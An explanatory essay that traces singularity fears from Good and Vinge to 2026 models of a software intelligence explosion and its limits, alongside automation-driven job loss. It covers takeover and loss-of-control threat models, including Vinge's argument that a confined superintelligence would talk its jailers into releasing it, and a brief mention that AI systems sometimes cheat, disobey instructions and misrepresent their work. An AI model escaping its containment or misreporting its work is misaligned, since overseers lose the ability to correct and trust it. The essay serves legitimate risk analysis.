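# The singularity as a catastrophe, and how it differs from AI's near-term opportunities and job losses

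## What does "the singularity" mean, and when did it become a warning?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can predict or steer. Some researchers expect a catastrophe at that point, because AI systems able to do AI research would build ever better successors and humans would lose control of the result. Other people think this unlikely, or worry more about what AI is already doing to jobs and the economy. Both concerns took their modern form in the early 1960s, when they appeared on neighbouring pages of the same book, and writers since then have not always kept them separate.

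### Three meanings of one word

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, uses "singularity" for the steep late stage of a steady acceleration in technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he found that the price and performance of computing had improved exponentially over a century. He extended the trend to predict machines of human ability by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. In his account, the acceleration comes from each generation of technology helping people build the next, not from a single machine.

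Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "the singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had already run into this problem. The harder they tried to extrapolate, the sooner they met "an opaque wall across the future".

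The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism for the singularity, the intelligence explosion. This is a sharp acceleration of AI development caused by AI systems improving AI, so that years of progress take months or less. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better system, which helps build a better one still.

These ideas are hard to reconcile. In 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that Kurzweil extends his trend lines into a period that Vinge thought nobody could predict, and that a smooth curve is inconsistent with Good's sudden upswing.

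The destructive scenario relies on the intelligence explosion, in which a runaway loop could put machines far ahead of their makers before the makers had learned to manage them. Steady acceleration would give people some time to notice and repair faults, and a limit on prediction doesn't imply that the outcome will be good or bad. Even an intelligence explosion would need further steps to end in disaster, and most of the terms in this debate describe one of those steps.

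Accounts of the singularity usually start with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, so a forecast date for AGI means little without the definition behind it. AGI systems doing AI research might then produce superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that matter to their future. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects, including survival under machines that nobody could remove.

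Any of these steps could fail even if the others held. If humans stayed in control of an intelligence explosion, it would be a singularity without a disaster. People could also, in principle, lose control of AI that had improved quite slowly.

### Good's argument and its condition

The fear is older than the computer. The timeline of early warnings in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good had worked with Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the war, where they discussed intelligent machines.

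By 1959 Good had described the intelligence explosion. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that once a machine is good enough at designing machines, all the problems of science will pass to machines and people will no longer need to work. In the next sentence he added that the result could be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race".

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the steps. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance at an "explosive" rate, by which he meant far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen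 in 1978. He expected the machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient "low-grade robots", so they would need to offer sound political and economic advice to compensate. In the next item in the book, which is about automation, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job.

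The most widely cited version of the argument is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good accepted that a machine of only human ability would be a bad bargain, since human brains are cheaper to produce in the ordinary way, but he said twice the money would probably buy ultraintelligence. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

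The argument is logically tidy, but it doesn't establish how fast machines would improve or what goals they would have. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, a machine that designs better machines may still progress slowly, which is why economists later built growth models of the process.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd, since people would be learning how to control the machine from the machine itself. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat observes that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on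 building the machine early. Good was hopeful in 1965, with one reservation, but he later reversed himself. In a biographical note from 1998 that Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a machine takeover.

### The other fear of 1964

Good finished his first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to a note of his reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Between those dates, on 22 March 1964, a group of 26 writers, academics and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The group, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), warned of "cybernation", the combination of the computer with the automated self-regulating machine, which it said gave almost unlimited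 productive capacity and needed less and less human labour.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution worried about income. It argued that most people obtain the right to consume by holding a job. As machines take over production, displaced workers fall back on small welfare payments and buy less, so other workers lose their jobs too, even though the factories could supply everyone. As evidence, it cited productivity per man-hour, which had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, and unemployment, which had stayed at or above 5.5 percent throughout the decade so far. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work and had none, about twice the official count. The committee rejected slowing the technology down and asked instead for an adequate income for every family "as a matter of right".

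No machine disobeys in this account. The memorandum mentions the end of civilization, but the danger comes from nuclear weapons, the "weaponry revolution" of its title.

A White House aide replied in April that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. Congress established the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August, and the commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. By then a tax cut and the war in Vietnam had helped bring unemployment down to about 4 percent. The jobless class that the committee saw forming did not appear when the committee expected, though a few years of low unemployment cannot refute a claim about automation's eventual effects.

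Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, already distinguished three fears: that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become clever enough to push people into a humiliating and inferior role, and that their neat answers would tempt people to hand over important decisions, including moral ones. He quickly dismissed the fear of unemployment. On machine superiority, he relied on Arthur Samuel of IBM, who consistently lost to his own checkers program. Samuel argued that a machine can do nothing original until a person has shown it how, so people remain superior. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

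That reassurance no longer holds up well, because it depended on people writing out the instructions, and the leading AI systems of the early 2020s were neural networks that had learned from data. Good had expected that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

### Vinge makes it a warning

Good never used the word "singularity". The computing pioneer John von Neumann had used it in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam wrote up in 1958, but von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge applied it to superhuman intelligence in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

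Ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge predicted that the human era would end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from computers that "wake up", networks that wake up along with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. In this paper his horizon and Good's explosion are the same event, since he expected greater minds to drive runaway progress.

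Vinge also took up the problem of control, which Good had left in a clause. He thought Good had understood the runaway but declined to follow it to its worst consequences. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Locking it up would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would eventually give them helpful advice that set it free. Building in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine weaker than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Competition would also defeat a ban, which would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first.

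The paper is a landmark because Vinge wrote in it that the physical extinction of the human race "is one possibility". He added that it might not be the scariest one, given how people treat animals. He attached no probability to extinction, and he supported his case with analogies and an argument about competition, not evidence about how such machines would behave. He was also not sure there would be a singularity. If there were not, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, when designers could no longer automate the complexity of their work. Part of him wanted a singularity, and he wrote warmly of immortality and of humans becoming their own successors.

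In the paper, Vinge describes mass unemployment as an early symptom of the approaching singularity. He expected automation to take "higher and higher level jobs," leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite, so that the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true.

### Hope, alarm and the jobs estimate

Kurzweil made the idea popular by making it attractive. In his books, he predicted that people would merge with machines, cure disease and extend their lives indefinitely. He acknowledged dangers, but he thought the same technologies would provide defences against them.

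The best-known warning came from one of Kurzweil's readers, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and came away with a draft of Kurzweil's next book. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, accepted much of Kurzweil's forecast but, unlike Kurzweil, saw it as a danger. Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products may copy themselves, so that one mistake or malicious act could spread without limit. He asked scientists to give up certain lines of research. The essay did much to make the public think of the singularity as a disaster, although its argument rests more on self-replication than on Good's loop.

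The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, returned to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The institute, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky and colleagues (2010) wrote that its aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and treated "the Singularity" as a later name for what Good had described. People who worry about such an explosion still use the term this way.

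Fear for jobs returned in September 2013, when the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment*. They asked machine-learning specialists to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, trained a statistical model on those judgements and on official descriptions of the work, and applied it to 702 occupations. By their estimate, 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne were estimating what computers could technically do and expressly declined to predict how many jobs would be lost, but newspapers often reported the figure as such a prediction.

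Less than a year later another Oxford academic, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal. The physicist Stephen Hawking brought the warning to a mass audience. He told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race, since it might redesign itself at an increasing rate while people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. Hawking was describing Good's intelligence explosion, but he assumed the machine would not be docile enough to control. Two years later, he raised a separate concern in *The Guardian*, writing that AI would extend job destruction deep into the middle classes.

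### Two economic singularities

Economists and futurists later gave the phrase "economic singularity" two meanings. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, asked in a 2015 paper whether the world was approaching one. He meant a period of explosive growth, in which computing and AI improve until they can replace other inputs to production and the economy then grows at an ever faster rate. He devised several tests of whether this was under way. Most came out negative, and he concluded that it was not near.

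In 2016 the British writer Calum Chace published a book called *The Economic Singularity*. He used the term for the point at which most people can never again find paid work, because machines do nearly everything better and more cheaply, and society needs another way to distribute income. He distinguished this from the technological singularity, which he expected later, if it came at all. "The Triple Revolution", a memorandum sent to President Johnson in 1964, had raised a similar concern about jobs and income.

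In theory, an economy could pass Nordhaus's threshold while most people still had jobs, or Chace's while growing at an ordinary pace. Neither threshold requires people to lose control of a machine. A headline about an economic singularity may therefore refer to growth rates or wages, but seldom to extinction. All these meanings were in use when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within four months, an open letter had raised job losses and loss of control in adjoining sentences.

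## Why might AI progress run away once AI does AI research?

Good's 1965 argument left open how fast machines would improve one another. Researchers have since tried to quantify the process, focusing on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and training methods alone drive the acceleration while the stock of chips stays fixed.

The argument is that once AI systems take over the tasks of AI research, the research workforce would become enormous, because copies of those systems are cheap. That workforce would improve AI software, which would make the workforce larger and more capable, and the loop would repeat.

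### From assistant to workforce

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* that much of AI research is routine engineering and that radical new ideas are rare. He describes researchers taking a system that works, enlarging it, finding out what breaks, fixing it and enlarging it again.

AI systems had become good at many of these chores by the time he wrote. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. PostTrainBench is harder because the AI system has to improve a small language model by training it further. In spring 2026, the best systems achieved about half as much improvement as human researchers had.

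Clark put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 60 percent, and gave 30 percent for 2027. He defined full automation as a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, being able to train its own successor without human help. His figure for 2027 was lower because he thought research needs some creativity, which AI systems had not yet shown in a major way. If full automation has not happened by the end of 2028, he expects people will have to invent a way around some basic flaw in current methods. The forecast is a personal judgement based largely on benchmarks, which he acknowledges have faults. It also covers only automation, and AI could do all the research without progress getting faster and faster.

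The size of the automated workforce depends on compute, the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained it can run many copies. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this point in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They estimated that a developer able to train a frontier model in early 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would rise to many millions within a few years.

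Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reached a similar figure for OpenAI alone. They started from the roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. They divided this by the 500,000 or so tokens that AI models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. The result is a workforce of about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ.

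This assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers will cost no more to run than present ones. Eth and Davidson also consider a less favourable case, in which an AI system needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may also not be able to replace one genius.

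"Software" in this debate means everything except the chips, including the algorithms, training data, network design and the tools around a finished model. Better software may let the same chips run more copies of a model, or let each copy do things that earlier ones could not. Efficiency is easier to measure than new ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Eth and Davidson combined this with evidence on the cost of running models and estimated a doubling time of about six months for both. At that pace, a fixed stock of chips could run four times as many AI researchers after a year.

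### Software, chip design and chip factories

AI could also improve the chips it runs on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the software loop from a chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them.

The software loop is the fastest. Its main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, but developers can make some improvements to a finished model much more quickly. In the chip-technology loop, factories can start making a new design within weeks, but they need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Changes to the manufacturing process take longer because factories have to install them first. The chip-production loop is the slowest because a new factory takes years to build.

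The slow loops may be more powerful, however. If robots could do all the work of building robots and factories, twice as many robots would build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots would increase output further. Davidson and colleagues give the chip-production loop about an 80 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 50 percent for software. They give all three together 90 percent. They describe these estimates as very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

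An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen even if the software loop turned out to be too weak to cause one alone. In Davidson and colleagues' gradual scenario, progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up as automated industry expands. In their bumpy scenario, a burst of software progress ends after a thousandfold gain, and chips later drive a slower acceleration. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips. Davidson and colleagues think the takeoff of minutes, hours or days that Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* is very unlikely, because training takes time and compute is limited.

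The type of explosion would also affect who held power. A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, probably one or more American companies. The slower loops would need chip firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and eventually mines, power plants and builders in many countries.

### A simple model of the software loop

Eth and Davidson guess that the arrival of millions of automated researchers might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two. After this one-time jump in speed, progress could slow down again, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

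They illustrate the two possibilities with imaginary research papers. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next one takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles.

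Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and each one after that is quicker still. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but here the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software efficiency, S, doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, R. In suitable units, S = R^r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R grows by an amount proportional to S each month, so its percentage growth rate is proportional to S/R. The percentage growth rate of S is r times as high. Since R = S^(1/r), the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1−1/r), and each doubling of S multiplies that rate by 2^(1−1/r).

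The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Growth rate after each doubling | Successive doublings, in months | Total time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times as high | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 … | about 20.5 months |
| 1 | unchanged | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 … | no limit |
| 0.7 | 0.74 times as high | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 … | no limit |

At r = 2, the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take just under 20 months. Under the formula, infinitely many more doublings follow in about the next three weeks.

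The formula produces an infinity because it assumes r stays above 1 forever, so the infinity is not a prediction. In reality r must fall, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. At that limit, further research achieves nothing and r is zero. The formula could still describe the period before then, but nobody knows how long that period would be. Davidson and colleagues estimate, with large uncertainty, that software efficiency could improve about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

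Even a fizzle could be fast for a while. If automation had already cut the doubling time to one month, then at r = 0.7 software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson reckon that better software, better chips and higher spending have recently produced roughly the same improvement in a year when combined. In this case, though, AI would already be capable of doing AI research.

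The model leaves out much of what happens in a laboratory. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and this may be a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Training takes time, data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and people may decide to slow the process down. The model also leaves out that companies would probably go on buying chips, which would speed progress up.

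### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Epoch AI did this for computer vision, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

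Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures twice. The data on AI mostly measure the efficiency of training, so they leave out improvements that developers make to a model after training and much of the gain in ability. Eth and Davidson thought that each omission might double r, so they guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because compute had grown quickly throughout the period and some of the software progress may have depended on it. These adjustments are mostly judgement, and they are large enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

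Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, they gave about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

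Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report the 90 percent intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these include values below 1, so they allow for progress to fizzle out rather than run away. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting each subfield's published authors, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. They warned that the whole debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and called for experiments.

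Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is a good reason to take the possibility seriously. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are based on human researchers' progress while compute was growing rapidly. A single mistake about how much compute contributed to that progress could make most of them too high.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

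The formula treats improvement as continuous, as if each advance took effect as soon as someone found it. In practice, turning an advance into a better AI system takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows how much this delay matters. He calls the time for one cycle of the loop the "generation time".

If every generation of AI takes three months, only finitely many generations can fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so AI capability can't become infinite by a particular date. Growth could still be faster than exponential. If each generation brought more doublings than the last, the doubling time would shrink towards zero even though each generation still took three months.

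For the curve to reach infinity by some date, the time each generation takes must shrink towards zero quickly enough that the total stays finite. Generations that take a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on all fit into one year. Generations that take a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters much less, and can even shrink from one generation to the next, as long as the total improvement has no upper bound.

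This was hard to see in earlier models, because in the power-law equations they normally use, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord's r is the exponent in such an equation and differs from Eth and Davidson's r, though the threshold is 1 for both. Ord also points out that models of efficiency describe an explosion of labour, and that we may learn little about intelligence from them.

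Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might rewrite the tools around it in seconds, but the gains from doing only that would soon run out. He finds it more plausible that progress would start as an exponential at human speed, and that its growth rate would then rise as automation shortened the generation time. Once the generation time could shrink no further, progress would continue as a much steeper exponential until it levelled off at some ceiling. Hardware, algorithms or a lack of training data might impose that ceiling well below the limits of intelligence.

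None of this makes an explosion safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Ord's analysis also implies that an explosion would be harder to recognise, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the loop. Measurements over a short period can provide some evidence of an explosion but can't confirm one. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times.

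### The September 2026 paper by Chan, Hinton, Bengio and others

The argument gained some prominent backers with the paper by Chan and colleagues. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on their model.

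One definition of an intelligence explosion is AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. This definition doesn't require infinite growth or a machine that surpasses people at everything.

They begin with how much AI research AI already does, citing evidence such as Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026. They expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over completely, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies keep detailed records of how they do it. The best systems can complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, and a tentative extrapolation suggests that AI could complete projects lasting months by mid-2028. They also acknowledge that these systems sometimes cheat, disobey instructions and misrepresent their work.

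Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of diminishing returns. They start with software quality doubling in 4.5 months and calculate that each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 31 percent. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today. This assumes that r stays at its estimated level and that no other bottleneck appears.

How quickly AI progress accelerates also depends on how much adding researchers speeds up research. The averaged estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of research by about 2.6. The economic model that Ord describes allows at most a factor of two, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With a factor of two and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

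The evidence on other obstacles is thinner. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think AI systems can generate much of their own data for AI research by testing changes and observing the results, though this may not work in fields such as biology. A theoretical model suggests that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could make up for tasks that resist automation, but nobody has good data on which tasks those are. There is also no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to a software intelligence explosion, but that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start one.

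If an explosion did happen, they expect it could bring medical cures and new technologies, such as atom-by-atom manufacturing, years or decades early. They also name three risks.

- **Society may be unable to keep up.** An explosion would bring forward biological and cyber attacks, disruption of the labour market and loss of control over AI, and leave less time to prepare for any of them. Defences that need physical work could fall behind. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.
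- **People may lose oversight and control.** As humans do less of the research, they could lose the chance and the expertise to catch faults, and a misaligned system might corrupt its successors. At the extreme, the authors think this could lead to human extinction.
- **Checks on power may fail.** Governments and companies can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first.

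All of these effects are uncertain. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI could also accelerate safety research, and its spread to other developers could help preserve checks on power.

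The paper's first policy priority is to find out what happens inside AI companies. Better estimates of r would require data on how companies divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for AI workers, and outsiders can't see most of this. The paper recommends that governments consider standard reporting requirements, independent evaluation of AI systems before companies use them internally, and auditors who work inside the companies.

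They also want governments to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Options include limits on how fast capabilities may increase, isolated networks for some automated research, procedures for pausing particular work in data centres, and tools for verifying international agreements. They warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

Their remaining priority is to prepare emergency plans for severe labour-market effects, geopolitical instability and loss of control, along with safeguards on how governments themselves use AI. They want much of this work to start now because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish.

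## What could prevent a rapid explosion, and has one begun?

Sceptics doubt that AI progress would become explosive even if AI did much of the research. They argue that good ideas get scarcer, that experiments need chips, that some research tasks will still need people, and that society adopts new technology slowly. AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and their estimates rose noticeably in November 2026.

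### Ideas get harder to find

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an explosion rests on an assumption nobody has properly defended, that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence. In most fields researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. His main example is the computer chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that extra computing power often brings modest gains in ability. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear improvement.

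People who expect an explosion can accept all of this and still argue that better AI software, unlike a better chip design, adds researchers, perhaps faster than ideas get harder to find. That would require r, the returns to research effort, to be above 1, and most central estimates were somewhat above 1.

The reply shows that harder ideas need not stop an explosion, but if r is only slightly above 1, a modest obstacle elsewhere would be enough to stop the acceleration. An explosion would also require r to stay above 1 through many doublings, and no historical data can show that it would.

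### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers may achieve little if they are all waiting for the same chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they use only half a percent more, it is 0.5. When the elasticity is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but when it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many researchers are added.

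Suppose that compute, K, and research labour, L, carry equal weight, that both start at 1, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Research output is then

1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

With ten times the labour and the same compute, output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times what it was. With unlimited labour, the second term disappears and output is 1 / 0.5, so a company using today's chips could at most double its research, however many researchers it had.

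| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer the real elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This implied an elasticity of about 2.6, high enough to allow an explosion.

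Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation using the number of experiments instead of raw compute. As the leading models grew, the cost of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that extra staff could not replace them. This time the estimated elasticity was about zero. In their model, an elasticity below 1 permits an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. In that case, a fixed team of humans could set one off without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

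The data don't show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate from Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. Using the wrong fraction wouldn't matter if the true fraction had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong if the true fraction changed over the decade.

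Davidson and others reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. In the worked example, doubling K from 1 to 2 raises the ceiling from 2 to 4, and the next doubling raises it to 8. AI researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones.

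The reply works only if the experiments that matter are ones that need less compute. When researchers have to test ideas on something close to the largest current model, better algorithms don't help much, because companies also use those algorithms to make the largest model better. If results carried over reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size, a company could run a thousand times as many. But that is a one-time gain unless AI keeps getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

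The available evidence gives some support to the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues report a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Small experiments may therefore miss much of the benefit, and some better algorithms may be of little use until there is more compute to run them on. However, researchers expected compute to keep growing, so they may have looked for methods that suit large models, which could also explain the gap. They might find different methods if chips ran short. Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test that would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but note that it would be expensive.

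### Some tasks may still need people

Human labour could be a bottleneck too. If a tenth of research work needs a person and AI does the rest instantly, the whole process can go at most ten times as fast, however many AI researchers are added.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of this problem in which better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If efficiency improves without new capability, the tasks left to people soon limit the speed-up. If their share falls from a tenth to a twentieth, the maximum speed-up in the simple example rises from tenfold to twentyfold. The best reply to this objection is therefore that AI may become able to do the tasks that only people can do today. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so a shortage of compute could still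 limit the speed-up.

In June 2026 Epoch AI divided the work of researchers and engineers at frontier companies into 62 tasks and estimated AI's typical share of each. AI already took the lead in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still chose what to work on, decided what to release and allocated compute. The ratings were best guesses and described normal practice, not the most that AI could do.

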